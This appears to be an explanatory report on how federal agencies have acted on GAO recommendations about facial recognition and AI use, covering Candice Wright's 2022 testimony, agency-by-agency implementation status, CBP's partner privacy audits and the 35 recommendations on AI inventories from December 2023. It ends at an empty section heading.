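# GAO's recommendations on federal AI use: Candice N. Wright's testimony and reports, and what agencies did

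## Wright's role and how GAO follows up its recommendations

Candice N. Wright is a director at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the nonpartisan audit agency that works for Congress. In 2022 she testified to a House subcommittee on federal agencies' use of facial recognition, and in 2025 and 2026 she co-led GAO reports on how agencies use and buy artificial intelligence. In some of this work, GAO recommended specific changes to named agencies. Agencies have carried out some of these recommendations, but many others are open, meaning that GAO has not yet judged them to be carried out, even where the agency agreed or began work.

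Congress created GAO in 1921 to examine the use of federal money, and later laws expanded its job to include whether programs work. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a 15-year term. Almost all of its audits begin with requests from members of Congress or mandates written into law. Orice Williams Brown, then acting comptroller general, told a Senate subcommittee that this work takes up 95 percent or more of GAO's resources (Brown 2026, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*).

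### Wright's work on AI

Wright joined GAO in July 2004, according to *Candice Wright*, a speaker biography from AGA, a professional association for government accountants. She works in the Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, where she is responsible for reviews of federally funded research, intellectual property and the government's efforts to bring new technology to market. She previously led audits of federal contracting, foreign military sales and the defense supplier base, and ran GAO's office in Kabul. AI is not her main area. A 2024 copy of GAO's *Find an Expert* lists her fields as science, technology, contracting and defense supply, and lists artificial intelligence under GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas.

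Wright's AI work begins with *Facial Recognition Technology* (Wright, 2022), her June 29, 2022 statement to a subcommittee of the House science committee, which brought together three earlier GAO reports. She and Kevin Walsh led GAO's July 2025 report on generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which found that the number of generative AI uses at selected agencies rose roughly ninefold within a year. She then led GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review of 13 AI purchases at four agencies, with William Russell, who directs GAO's work on contracting and national security purchases.

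Wright and Thomas led the last item, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on May 21. It is a framework for judging how competitive the United States is in AI. Analysts can use it to compare the country with others or track its progress over time, and then to identify policies that might improve its position. GAO said it built the framework because nations that fall behind in a global AI competition risk losing economic advantage. The framework differs somewhat from the rest of Wright's AI work because it covers the country's standing rather than how agencies run their own systems.

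Wright's colleagues were responsible for two closely related pieces of work. Walsh led the work on the 35 recommendations on federal AI rules that GAO issued in December 2023. Courtney LaFountain is the contact for *AI in Small Business Contracting*, GAO's May 2026 report on the Small Business Administration. She was acting director in GAO's financial markets team when she testified about that agency five months earlier (LaFountain, 2025, *Small Business Administration*).

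The 2022 statement is Wright's only known testimony on AI. Other GAO officials have since spoken to Congress on the subject:

- Ariga (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, addressed a House committee in January 2024 on GAO's own work with the technology.
- Harris (2025), in *Veterans Affairs*, testified in September 2025 on AI at the Department of Veterans Affairs.
- Thomas (2026), in *Fraud and Improper Payments*, testified in January 2026 on what agencies need before AI can help them against fraud.

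Wright discussed the generative AI findings in an August 2025 podcast interview, Fed Gov Today's *From 32 to 282* (2025).

### The life of a recommendation

GAO follows much the same procedure whoever leads the audit. Its *Agency Protocols* (GAO, 2019) describe the procedure and govern how its auditors deal with the agencies they examine.

GAO normally starts a review by sending the agency a letter that states the subject, who requested the work and the questions GAO hopes to answer. It expects a first meeting, the entrance conference, within 14 days of asking for one. Auditors then gather records and interview officials, and hold an exit conference with the agency when the work is nearly done.

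Next, GAO sends the agency a draft and generally allows 7 to 30 days for comment. It asks for a single agency-wide position on the findings and recommendations, with reasons for any disagreement. If the agency concurs, or formally agrees, with a recommendation, it usually does so at this stage, before the report is public.

After GAO publishes a report, federal law requires the agency to give GAO a statement of what it has done or plans to do about each recommendation. GAO staff keep discussing progress with agency officials, especially toward the end of each fiscal year, and post the status of recommendations in a public database. The database leaves out those that an agency considers classified or sensitive.

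Under the definitions on GAO's *Recommendations* page, a recommendation stays open until GAO marks it "Closed-implemented" or "Closed-not implemented". Because a closed recommendation may not have been implemented, any count of closures has to separate the two closed statuses. GAO updates a recommendation's status only after confirming what the agency did, so an agency's own report that it has finished is not enough to change the status.

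GAO reports that agencies implement about 75 percent of its recommendations over four years. A recommendation that is still open after one or two years is therefore weak evidence that an agency is unwilling to act on it, though one still open after five years is stronger evidence.

The early stages can be slow. GAO began the audit for its Small Business Administration report in September 2024, convened a panel of outside experts the following summer, and published the report on May 4, 2026, about 20 months after starting. It sent the draft to five agencies, none of which had comments. The Small Business Administration agreed with the report's one recommendation, on keeping its public list of AI uses, and GAO listed it as open on publication.

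### Why agreement is not implementation

Concurring with a recommendation takes an agency little work, since officials only have to read a draft and accept that a change would be sensible. Making the change means rewriting a policy and assigning someone to apply it, often under different officials. In the acquisitions report, all four agencies concurred and GAO listed all four recommendations as open. This shows only that GAO records agreement and implementation separately, because no agency could have finished by the day of publication (April 13, 2026).

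The facial recognition work is better evidence. A year before Wright testified in June 2022, GAO asked 13 agencies to track their employees' use of outside facial recognition systems and assess the risks. The agencies generally agreed. By the time she testified, three had set up tracking but had not yet assessed the risks.

GAO can examine agencies, but it cannot order them to adopt its recommendations. Title 31 of the US Code, as GAO summarizes it, allows GAO to investigate the use of federal funds, evaluate government programs, obtain agency records, and go to court if an agency withholds them.

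GAO cannot compel agencies to act on its recommendations, so it relies on persuasion. It publishes its findings, gives some unimplemented recommendations priority status, and writes to department heads about them. GAO's *Priority Recommendations* page sets out the grounds for that status, such as large savings or compliance with the law. GAO can also take the matter to Congress, which can compel agencies to act. Brown counted more than 30 provisions in the fiscal 2026 spending bills that directed agencies to act on GAO's findings and recommendations.

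Congress could do the same for AI. H.R. 8664, a House bill, would direct the Small Business Administration to implement the May 2026 recommendation and send Congress a plan within 45 days of enactment, according to the text on CongressDocket, an unofficial bill tracker. The agency has agreed to the recommendation, but if the bill became law, it would be legally required to carry it out.

### Statutes, executive orders and memoranda

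GAO audits agencies against the rules that apply to them, and some rules on federal AI use are easier to undo than others.

A statute is a law that Congress enacts, and it binds agencies until it expires or Congress amends or repeals it. An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. Agencies must follow it as far as the Constitution and statutes allow, but the same president or a later one can revoke it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that guides agencies on using and buying AI, issues memoranda that usually explain how to carry out a statute or an order. Agencies must comply with a memorandum's requirements, but OMB can replace it with a new one.

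The change of administration in 2025 showed these differences. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, contained over 100 requirements for agencies. President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, and three days later called for a revision of OMB's two AI memoranda. On April 3, OMB replaced them with M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it. None of these changes required a vote in Congress, and the AI statutes of 2020 and 2022 stayed in force. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a September report by Walsh, found 94 government-wide AI requirements in statutes, orders and OMB guidance as of July 2025.

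Most federal agencies must compile a yearly inventory of their AI use cases, send it to OMB and publish it. This requirement is based on all three kinds of rule, and the Department of Defense is exempt. GAO defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, procures or uses AI. The inventory covers systems in operation, pilots, and uses retired within the past year.

President Trump created the inventory in December 2020 through Executive Order 13960, which remained in force after the 2025 rescissions. Congress also required the inventory in the Advancing American AI Act in December 2022, but only through 2027. GAO notes that OMB's guidance sets no end date. Unless Congress extends the statute, after 2027 the inventory will depend on an executive order and guidance that a president or OMB could withdraw.

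### Fewer staff and incomplete answers

Follow-up takes staff time, and GAO has less of it each year. Brown reported the equivalent of 3,556 full-time employees in fiscal 2025 and 3,353 in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, she requested a 5.9 percent budget increase, which would support 3,210. Even with that increase, staffing would be 10.2 percent below its level at the end of fiscal 2024. She attributed the decline to a budget that has been flat since 2024, while GAO has had to pay for inflation, raises and health insurance.

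GAO's AI workload, meanwhile, is growing. Will (2026), in *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*, reported in October that GAO had made the use and oversight of AI one of its goals for 2027 to 2032 and promised to hire AI specialists faster. Brown's figures do not show how many people work on follow-up, so the effect on any particular recommendation is a guess, though it seems unlikely to be good.

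Auditors also depend on agencies to answer their questions. The clearest recent case of agencies failing to do so came in an audit that was not about AI. From March 2025 to September 2026, GAO examined which data systems at six agencies were open to teams from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that GAO found DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems at four agencies, but did not establish how far that access went.

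The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Education gave only partial answers, citing lawsuits or the nature of the information. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not respond. The general counsel of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration argued that GAO had no authority to audit at the request of a committee's ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. GAO replied that it had ample authority and a statutory right to the information.

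The counsel's objection has some basis, since the statute refers to requests from a committee. But the statute also lets the comptroller general open an evaluation without any request. Past practice also supports GAO's position. Two ranking members requested its report on AI at the Small Business Administration, and agency officials gave interviews and provided an internal list of AI uses for that report.

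Cooperation on AI has also been uneven. OMB and the White House science office declined to meet with GAO for its September 2025 report on federal AI requirements, although the science office sent written comments. Officials from both had given interviews for GAO's generative AI report, published two months earlier.

GAO may soon have a new head to handle such disputes. In November 2026 President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director, as comptroller general (Heckman, 2026, *Trump taps OMB deputy to lead GAO amid rushed selection process*). At his hearing, Senate Democrats questioned his independence, partly because of his ties to Russell Vought, who has said that GAO "shouldn't exist" (Bracken, 2026, *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’*). Ueland promised to be impartial. OMB, which he would be leaving, is among the 19 agencies that received the 35 AI recommendations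 of 2023.

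## Facial recognition: the 2022 testimony and its recommendations

The oldest recommendations in Wright's AI work concern facial recognition, so agencies have had the most time to carry them out. She presented them in her June 2022 testimony to the House science subcommittee, but they came from her colleagues' audits. Gretta Goodwin led the June 2021 report that made 26 recommendations to 13 law enforcement agencies. Rebecca Gambler is the contact for a September 2020 report that made five recommendations to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP).

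### How the technology compares faces

A facial recognition system converts a photo or video still into a template, a mathematical representation of the face. An algorithm then calculates how similar the template is to others.

Verification, or one-to-one matching, compares a photo with another photo that supposedly shows the same person, as when someone unlocks a phone. Identification, or one-to-many matching, compares one person's photo with a gallery of many people's photos to find a possible match, as when an investigator has a picture of an unknown suspect.

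Gambler (2022), in *Facial Recognition Technology*, explained that CBP's system builds a gallery from photos of the people on a flight's passenger list and compares each traveler with it. If CBP has no passenger list or no existing photo, the system can compare the traveler with a passport photo instead. Criminal investigators may search far larger galleries. Clearview AI, which sells searches of photos gathered from the public internet, told GAO that it held roughly 3 billion photos.

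### The two surveys

Wright's statement drew on two surveys. The first, which GAO published in August 2021, asked the 24 largest federal agencies about all their uses of facial recognition in fiscal year 2020. Eighteen reported using it. Wright told the subcommittee that the most common use was letting staff unlock their work phones, which 14 agencies did. Six agencies used the technology to generate leads in criminal investigations, and five used it to monitor places or control entry to them. Ten planned to expand their use by the end of fiscal 2023.

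The second survey covered only agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Goodwin (2021), in *Facial Recognition Technology*, chose 42 of the 86 such agencies listed in a government census. GAO emailed the questionnaire between April and November 2020, and all 42 answered. GAO asked about systems the agencies had owned since January 2015, but about their use of other organizations' systems only from April 2018 to March 2020. It chose the shorter period because some agencies had no records of such use, and their employees had to rely on memory.

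Fourteen of the 42 agencies had used facial recognition in criminal investigations, and all 14 had used non-federal systems, which are owned by states, localities, companies or other outside bodies. Thirteen of the 14 had no way to track which of these systems their employees used. Officials at one agency first told GAO that employees used none. The agency then polled its staff and learned they had run more than 1,000 searches on a non-federal system.

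The exception was Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which was drawing up a list of approved systems and planned to use log-in sheets that supervisors could check.

The second survey probably missed some use of facial recognition. GAO left out inspectors general, the watchdog offices inside agencies, after their council said it knew of none that used the technology. But the first survey found that the inspector general's office at the Department of Health and Human Services began a Clearview AI pilot in September 2020. The pilot began too late to change the second survey's count, but it suggests that the council's answer was a weak reason to exclude all of them.

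The surveys also cannot show growth over time, because GAO asked different agencies different questions about overlapping periods. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition use increasing at US federal agencies faster than oversight* wrongly presented the 14 law enforcement agencies as an expansion during 2021, when their answers covered use up to March 2020.

### Obernolte's question about phones

Representative Jay Obernolte, the subcommittee's senior Republican, confused the surveys in a different way. He told Wright that the 13-out-of-14 figure had alarmed him until he realized most of those cases were people unlocking their own phones, according to the hearing transcript (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Privacy in the Age of Biometrics*, 2023). The number 14 appears in both surveys, which may explain the mix-up. Obernolte asked whether future surveys should separate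 people's use of their own data from the use of other people's.

Wright agreed with Obernolte that the distinction was important, but said the untracked use involved searching facial images in non-federal systems, for example in law enforcement. She added that headquarters staff perhaps did not have a good sense of what regional and local offices were doing. The finding was more serious than Obernolte had supposed because it concerned searches for other people's faces.

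Obernolte then asked whether agencies could learn about this use through procurement, since they would have to buy any commercial service. Wright said that some agencies had contracts, but that others might have used state and local systems or tried commercial ones during a test period. Gizmodo reported that vendors hand out trial accounts freely to attract customers. A check of purchases would miss both the trials and the use of state and local systems.

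Representative Stephanie Bice asked whether any federal law required agencies to track this information. Wright pointed to two broader laws. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits how agencies collect, use and disclose personal information, and the E-Government Act of 2002 requires them to assess the privacy effects of their systems. When Bice suggested that Congress might require periodic assessments, Wright replied that the E-Government Act already called for assessments, but that agencies did them to varying extents.

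### Why tracking had to come before risk assessment

GAO recommended that each of the 13 agencies track which non-federal systems its employees used in investigations and then assess the risks. An agency could meet the first recommendation without logging every search.

The order matters because the risks depend on the system, and an agency cannot check a system that it does not know its employees are using. For example, in an assessment completed in May 2020, ICE planned to check before using an outside system that it could send photos in encrypted form, that the owner would not keep or share them, and that the owner had safeguards for sensitive personal information. ICE would also consult accuracy tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory.

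Wright's written statement described the main dangers:

- **Breaking privacy law.** An agency that has not worked out which privacy rules apply to a system may violate them.
- **Leaks.** A system's owner could share sensitive details of an investigation, such as a suspect's photo. Hackers could also steal facial data, and a person can change a stolen password but not a face.
- **Errors.** Wright told Bice that poor matches could lead investigators to chase a useless lead or miss a good one. Goodwin's report added that a system could wrongly point to innocent people, and cited NIST's 2019 finding that the accuracy of many algorithms varied with race, sex and age.

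Twelve agencies agreed to both recommendations, and the Postal Service agreed to one and part of the other. The objections were mostly about who was responsible. The criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) said they did not track outside systems because they did not own them, and postal inspectors said that governing a system's use was the owner's job. These explanations are weak because an owner cannot be expected to know whether headquarters approved an agency's searches or which federal rules apply to them.

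The Treasury Department, which includes the IRS, later told GAO that the investigators already had ways to track this use. The Postal Service said it tracked some systems. GAO kept both recommendations because neither agency had complete and current information. None of the 13 agencies told GAO that tracking would be infeasible, though six gave no view.

### The position in June 2022 and the critics

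At the time of the hearing, the Secret Service, the Fish and Wildlife Service and the Food and Drug Administration were the three agencies that GAO credited with tracking but not with risk assessments.

Techdirt's *GAO’s Facial Recognition Testimony Doesn’t Explain Why Federal Agencies Aren’t Fixing Problems* called the testimony "incredibly underwhelming" and complained that Wright gave no reason for the slow progress. The complaint was fair, although GAO's count was somewhat out of date. The Postal Inspection Service had told its inspectors in October 2021 to log their use of facial recognition, and CBP issued its tracking policy in the month of the hearing.

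Techdirt also complained about the survey. Five agencies had told GAO they did not use Clearview AI between April 2018 and March 2020, but BuzzFeed News had seen internal company data that contradicted them. Two of the five, the Capitol Police and the IRS investigators, were among the 13 agencies that received recommendations. Techdirt accused the agencies of lying, but the data alone cannot establish that, because an agency that does not track its employees' use of the technology could unknowingly give a false answer. Wright's testimony did not address the discrepancy.

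Others objected to the recommendations themselves. The 2021 report had found that six agencies ran searches on images from the unrest after George Floyd's death. The agencies said all the searches were to identify people suspected of crimes. Reason's *Federal Law Enforcement Is Running Roughshod Over Facial Recognition Privacy, Says GAO* quoted one critic who wanted a complete ban rather than regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, had also joined more than 40 organizations in calling for a ban on police use. At the hearing, however, Obernolte argued that heavy-handed rules could sacrifice valuable uses, such as finding victims of sex trafficking. GAO took neither side, since an agency could carry out both of its recommendations and keep running searches.

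### What the 13 agencies had done by March 2026

As of March 2026, GAO's status page for the 2021 report listed 17 of the 26 recommendations as implemented and five as open. GAO had closed the other four as "no longer valid" because the agencies said they had stopped using non-federal systems, which left nothing to assess. The dates below are those of the agency's action or of the evidence it gave GAO.

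| Agency | Tracking | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration | Implemented (December 2021) | Implemented (October 2022) |
| Postal Inspection Service | Implemented (October 2021) | Implemented (March 2023) |
| Secret Service | Implemented (January 2022) | Implemented (September 2024) |
| CBP | Implemented (June 2022) | Implemented (November 2024) |
| FBI | Implemented (August 2022) | Implemented (June 2025) |
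| Marshals Service | Implemented (October 2022) | Implemented (undated) |
| Fish and Wildlife Service | Implemented (January 2022) | No longer valid (August 2024) |
| IRS Criminal Investigation | Implemented (December 2022) | No longer valid (May 2024) |
| Capitol Police | Implemented (June 2023) | No longer valid (August 2024) |
| Park Police | Implemented (June 2023) | No longer valid (September 2024) |
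| Bureau of Diplomatic Security | Implemented (August 2025) | Open |
| Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) | Open, partially addressed | Open |
| Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) | Open, partially addressed | Open |

Agencies had implemented 65 percent of the recommendations after nearly five years, below GAO's usual rate of about 75 percent after four years. Excluding the four recommendations that GAO closed as no longer valid, the figure is 77 percent. Agencies acted on most of the recommendations by either measure, though critics had suspected they would simply ignore GAO. But the risk assessments were slow. The FBI took almost three years to go from a tracking policy to assessments that satisfied GAO.

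GAO accepted different kinds of tracking. Each time postal inspectors use an outside system, they record its name, the date and the case number. The Marshals Service requires employees to get approval and keeps a record of requests. Under CBP's policy, staff must notify its privacy office about any such technology they use or propose to use. Recording each use gives an agency the most information, though all three methods depend on employees following the rules.

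GAO closed four recommendations without an assessment, relying partly on what officials told it. The Fish and Wildlife Service had deactivated its accounts and ended its subscription, which is fairly solid evidence. For the IRS investigators and the Capitol Police, GAO cited officials' statements that they had not used outside systems since tracking began, or that tracking had found no use. BuzzFeed's reporting had contradicted earlier denials by both agencies. Their new tracking rules make the later statements more believable, but GAO's notes do not describe an independent check.

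Under an August 2025 policy, the technology office of the State Department's Bureau of Diplomatic Security will review facial recognition tools and keep a record of them. GAO accepted this as a tracking mechanism, but in its note on the open risk assessment recommendation, it says it is still monitoring whether the mechanism will capture facial recognition systems.

The other four open recommendations are for the DEA and ATF, both in the Justice Department. In December 2023 the department issued an interim policy that required its agencies to track facial recognition systems. The DEA and ATF told GAO that the department had since put the final policy on hold. The DEA therefore paused work on its own policy, and ATF never drafted one. The delay only partly excuses them, because the FBI and the Marshals Service, also in the department, set up tracking in 2022, before the interim policy existed.

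### The 2023 follow-up report

Wright told Obernolte that GAO was already studying how law enforcement agencies acquire commercial systems. That work probably became GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), which examined seven agencies in the Justice and Homeland Security departments. All seven began using commercial or nonprofit services without requiring staff to take training. The six agencies with usable data ran a total of about 60,000 searches before they required training. At the FBI, only 10 of the 196 employees who had accessed one service had completed facial recognition training.

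GAO made 10 recommendations, and the agencies agreed with all of them. They have since implemented seven. For example, the FBI began requiring training, and ICE now checks each year that only trained employees have Clearview AI accounts. As of January 2026, two recommendations to the Justice Department were still open, one to meet outstanding privacy requirements and one to check whether its agencies follow its privacy process. The department gave no expected completion date. As of July 2026, a recommendation that Homeland Security meet its own outstanding privacy requirements was also open.

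A recommendation can count as implemented before agencies change their practices. One of the seven recommendations asked the Justice Department for a plan, with dates, for issuing a facial recognition policy. GAO closed it when the department issued an interim policy in December 2023, but the DEA and ATF had yet to put that policy into practice in March 2026.

### CBP's audits of its partners

The recommendations to CBP concerned a separate program, which uses facial recognition to confirm the identity of travelers entering and leaving the country. Airlines and airports supply the cameras at departure gates. CBP forbids them to store travelers' photos or use them for their own purposes, and it can audit their compliance. But as of May 2020, it had audited only one of more than 20 airline partners and had no plan to audit the rest. GAO's *Facial Recognition* (2020) recommended that CBP develop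 and carry out a plan for privacy audits of its commercial partners, contractors and vendors.

CBP officials told GAO that such audits had generally not been a priority because partners and contractors had no access to the internal databases that hold personal information. But in 2019, that restriction did not stop a subcontractor from copying photos from a test at a land border crossing to its own network, against CBP's rules. Hackers later stole data from that network, though CBP found no evidence that the stolen data included the test photos. CBP security officials also said it was unclear whether an audit would have exposed the weakness.

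Progress came faster after that. By July 2022, CBP had completed five assessments of its air partners and had three more under way, Gambler told a House homeland security subcommittee. She said CBP still needed to audit partners at land and sea ports, as well as contractors and vendors with access to personal information. Graham (2022) covered the hearing in *Audits of CBP’s Facial Recognition Partners ‘Vital to Building Trust,’ Lawmaker Says*.

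GAO closed the recommendation as implemented based on evidence CBP supplied in December 2022. By then CBP had an audit plan and had conducted 10 assessments over three fiscal years. It planned four more in fiscal 2023 and intended to begin at seaports by fiscal 2024. GAO's closing note does not mention audits at land ports or of contractors, both of which Gambler had called for five months earlier. The closure shows that CBP had a working audit program, but not that it had audited everyone who handled travelers' data.

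CBP implemented three of the other four recommendations, which covered its privacy notices, its signs and its alerts about poor performance. In the remaining one, GAO asked CBP to meet its own target of photographing 97 percent of the travelers the program covered on departing flights. CBP had photographed about 80 percent in a 2019 test. It agreed with the recommendation but then dropped the target, saying that it could not require airlines to photograph every traveler and lacked the staff to cover every gate. The Department of Homeland Security approved the change in November 2022, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

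## The 35 recommendations on AI inventories and federal rules

In December 2023, under Walsh, GAO issued 35 recommendations to 19 agencies on how they keep track of their AI and follow the federal rules on it. These were broader than the facial recognition recommendations, which concerned a single technology. GAO did the audit on the comptroller general's own authority, starting in April 2022.

GAO reviewed 23 large civilian agencies and the White House offices that set AI policy. It left out the Department of Defense, which it had covered in other recent reports. It measured the agencies against 18 requirements from the AI in Government Act of 2020, two executive orders and an OMB memorandum.

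### Errors in the inventories

Twenty of the 23 agencies listed 1,241 AI uses in their inventories for fiscal 2022, more than half of them at NASA and the Department of Commerce. Only about 200 were in operation. The other three agencies reported no AI uses. GAO later found that one of them, the Small Business Administration, did not report its first inventory until March 2026.

Each entry had to name and describe the use, give a contact, state its stage of development and say whether the agency could make it public. GAO found that five agencies had done this for every use and 15 had not. Thirteen agencies left out required information. Agencies gave no stage for 346 entries and a stage that was not among the permitted choices for another 151. About 40 percent of the entries had no valid stage, which made it hard to count the systems in use.

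Nine agencies listed a total of 277 research and development uses, which the instructions generally excluded. Four agencies listed some uses twice. The Departments of Homeland Security and State included uses they later decided were not AI, and State removed 15 of them. Agencies blamed staff mistakes and different readings of the instructions, among other things.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) disputed GAO's findings about its inventory. VA had entered "FDA approved" as a stage of development because it thought none of the choices fit. It also said the instructions allowed it to list research that led to a product. GAO accepted the point about research and corrected its report, but kept the recommendation because VA was supposed to pick a stage from the list and could have explained its choice in a column for comments.

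### What GAO asked agencies to do

The table sorts the 35 recommendations by task and shows how many agencies had implemented by July 2025.

| Task | Recommendations | Main rules behind the task | Implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the AI inventory | 15 | Order 13960; Advancing American AI Act | 0 |
| Plan to bring AI applications into line with order 13960 or retire them | 10 | Order 13960 | 0 |
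| Review powers to regulate AI and send OMB a plan | 4 | Order 13859; memorandum M-21-06 | 1 |
| Carry out government-wide tasks | 6 | AI in Government Act; orders 13859 and 13960 | 3 |

The 15 inventory recommendations are nearly identical. GAO asked each agency to supply the missing information and make its data match the instructions.

Executive Order 13960 sets principles for federal AI, and agencies were supposed to have plans by August 2022 for following them. When GAO checked a year later, eight agencies had no plan and two had incomplete ones. Commerce and the Interior Department told GAO that their AI already complied with the order. The General Services Administration was waiting for a new executive order and memorandum.

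The recommendations on regulation went to the Departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security, the Interior and Transportation, which have powers over other people's use of AI. In 2020, OMB had told agencies with such powers to report them, along with the rules they were considering. Interior said it lacked the resources to do so.

OMB, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) were responsible for the six government-wide tasks. These included issuing guidance on using AI and setting up a federal job category for AI work.

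Ten of the 19 agencies agreed with their recommendations, three agreed in part and four took no position. OMB and OSTP each disagreed with one recommendation.

### Four recommendations implemented

As of July 2025, GAO counted four of the 35 recommendations as implemented: one at OMB, two at OPM and one at Transportation. The other 16 agencies had implemented none.

Three documents led to the four closures. In February 2024, OPM published a memorandum that listed federal rotational programs, which lend employees to other offices, and suggested how to use them to spread AI expertise. This satisfied two recommendations. Transportation satisfied another by reviewing its powers over AI and sending OMB its plans in April 2024. An executive order signed by President Biden satisfied the recommendation to OMB.

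OPM and Transportation also still had open recommendations after GAO closed one for each. OPM still had to create or update a job category for AI and write its own plan for order 13960. It had estimated the number of AI jobs and forecast future needs, but its officials doubted that a single category made sense for work that cuts across many occupations. That view is reasonable, but the AI in Government Act requires OPM to create a category or update an existing one. Transportation still had to fix its inventory. The new one it sent GAO in May 2024 followed an earlier year's instructions.

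In April 2026, 28 months after the report, GAO's status page still listed the same four recommendations as closed. GAO's notes on the individual recommendations all date from 2024, so the page may be missing later work. Even so, progress looks slow compared with the facial recognition report, where 10 of 13 agencies had implemented the recommendation to track outside systems after 29 months.

Missed deadlines are stronger evidence of delay. Eight agencies gave GAO completion dates between September 2024 and January 2025, but by July 2025 GAO had not credited any of them with implementing a recommendation. The new administration began revising AI policy in late January 2025, which may have disrupted some of this work, but most of the dates had passed by then.

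Agencies had trouble with their inventories partly because the instructions changed. The council of federal chief information officers issued new ones in 2023 and again in August 2024, so an agency that corrected its old entries could still fall short. The State and Treasury departments said in 2024 that they would update their inventories to match OMB's final guidance. Other agencies had not shown GAO that they had fixed their inventories. The Environmental Protection Agency said it had updated its inventory but did not provide a copy. Homeland Security provided its 2023 inventory, but GAO found that gaps remained.

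### Veterans Affairs, Treasury and USAID

VA gave GAO its 2023 inventory in June 2024, and GAO again found required information missing. The recommendation was still open in September 2025, when Harris warned a House subcommittee that VA could be using faulty data to manage its AI. Accurate data mattered more by then because VA's reported AI uses had risen from 40 in 2023 to 229 in 2024.

Treasury's inventory recommendation was also open, and in 2026 GAO was still finding the 2023 problems at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), a major part of the department. In a report that year, GAO recommended that the IRS thoroughly check the quality of its inventory entries and give staff clearer instructions so that they would report every use of AI. The IRS agreed to these and six other recommendations.

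In April 2026, GAO still listed its recommendation to the US Agency for International Development (USAID) as open, although the Trump administration had dismantled the agency in 2025 and moved its remaining programs to the State Department. GAO's latest note on the recommendation was from May 2024, when USAID told GAO that it expected to fix its inventory by January 31, 2025, or a month after submitting its 2024 inventory.

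GAO could close the USAID recommendation as no longer valid, as it did with four of the facial recognition recommendations. *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) reported in August that GAO had also closed eight of its priority recommendations to OMB for that reason. Until GAO updates the USAID entry, a count of open recommendations will include one that USAID can no longer carry out.

### Orders, laws and memoranda since 2019

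The rules behind the recommendations changed considerably after GAO wrote them. This table lists the main measures on federal AI use.

| Date | Measure | What it did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Order 13859 | Promoted AI research and called for guidance on regulating AI | Still in force in July 2025 |
| November 2020 | Memorandum M-21-06 | Told agencies how to approach regulating AI | Still in force in July 2025 |
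| December 2020 | Order 13960 | Set principles for federal AI and created the inventories | Still in force in July 2025 |
| December 2020 | AI in Government Act | Told OMB to issue guidance on AI use and OPM to plan for AI jobs | OMB must keep updating its guidance until 2037 |
| December 2022 | Advancing American AI Act | Put the inventory into law | The inventory duty lasts five years |
| October 2023 | Order 14110 | Gave agencies over 100 tasks on safe and responsible AI | Trump rescinded it in January 2025 |
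| March 2024 | Memorandum M-24-10 | Set rules for managing AI and its risks | M-25-21 replaced it |
| September 2024 | Memorandum M-24-18 | Set rules for buying AI | M-25-22 replaced it |
| January 2025 | Orders 14148 and 14179 | Rescinded order 14110; called for new memoranda and an AI action plan | The White House issued the plan in July 2025 |
| April 2025 | Memoranda M-25-21 and M-25-22 | Set new rules for using and buying AI | Most agency deadlines fell between mid-2025 and April 2026 |
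| July 2025 | Order 14319 | Required that language models bought by agencies be truthful and ideologically neutral | OMB issued contract guidance, M-26-04, in December 2025 |

When Trump rescinded order 14110, some of the work that agencies had done under it lost its original basis. GAO had checked 13 of the order's requirements on management and hiring, all due by March 2024, and found that agencies were acting on them. The Education Department had accepted GAO's recommendation only on the understanding that order 13960 had to be read together with order 14110. When the department last updated GAO, in May 2024, it was writing guidance to satisfy both orders.

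### The OMB roadmap and the inventory

In December 2020, Executive Order 13960 required OMB to publish a roadmap of the AI guidance it planned to write, with timelines and, where appropriate, a schedule for consulting the public. GAO found no such roadmap and recommended in its draft report that OMB post one. OMB's roadmap later satisfied the recommendation, which has stayed closed even though the roadmap is gone.

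Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, after GAO had sent OMB the draft report. OMB then disagreed with the recommendation, saying the order had superseded it by listing OMB's tasks and the deadlines for its guidance. GAO accepted that the order did what it had asked and marked the requirement as implemented in the final report, but still included the recommendation among the 35. In July 2024, GAO assessed the order in full and closed the recommendation as implemented.

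Six months later Trump rescinded the order, including its schedule. A year after the closure, GAO still counted the recommendation among the four implemented. This is defensible, because OMB had a published schedule when GAO closed the recommendation, and it issued two major memoranda in 2024. GAO also appears to regard the roadmap as a one-time task, since its 2025 list of continuing requirements does not include it. But the closure does not show whether OMB has a current roadmap.

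The inventory has a firmer legal basis because it is required by statute, as well as by an order and a memorandum. Rescinding order 14110 removed the basis for the chief information officers' 2024 reporting instructions, but agencies still had to report. OMB can change what an entry must contain, but neither it nor the president can cancel the statutory duty. The 15 inventory recommendations therefore kept their legal basis when the administration changed.

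GAO's other recommendation to OMB also rests on a statute, the AI in Government Act, which required OMB to issue guidance on using AI by September 2021, including a template for agencies' plans. OMB missed the deadline. It agreed with GAO's recommendation to issue the guidance, and M-24-10 met most of it in March 2024, but GAO kept the recommendation open because OMB had not provided the template. M-25-21 again requires OMB to produce a template for agencies' compliance plans but sets no due date.

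### The science office's unpublished list

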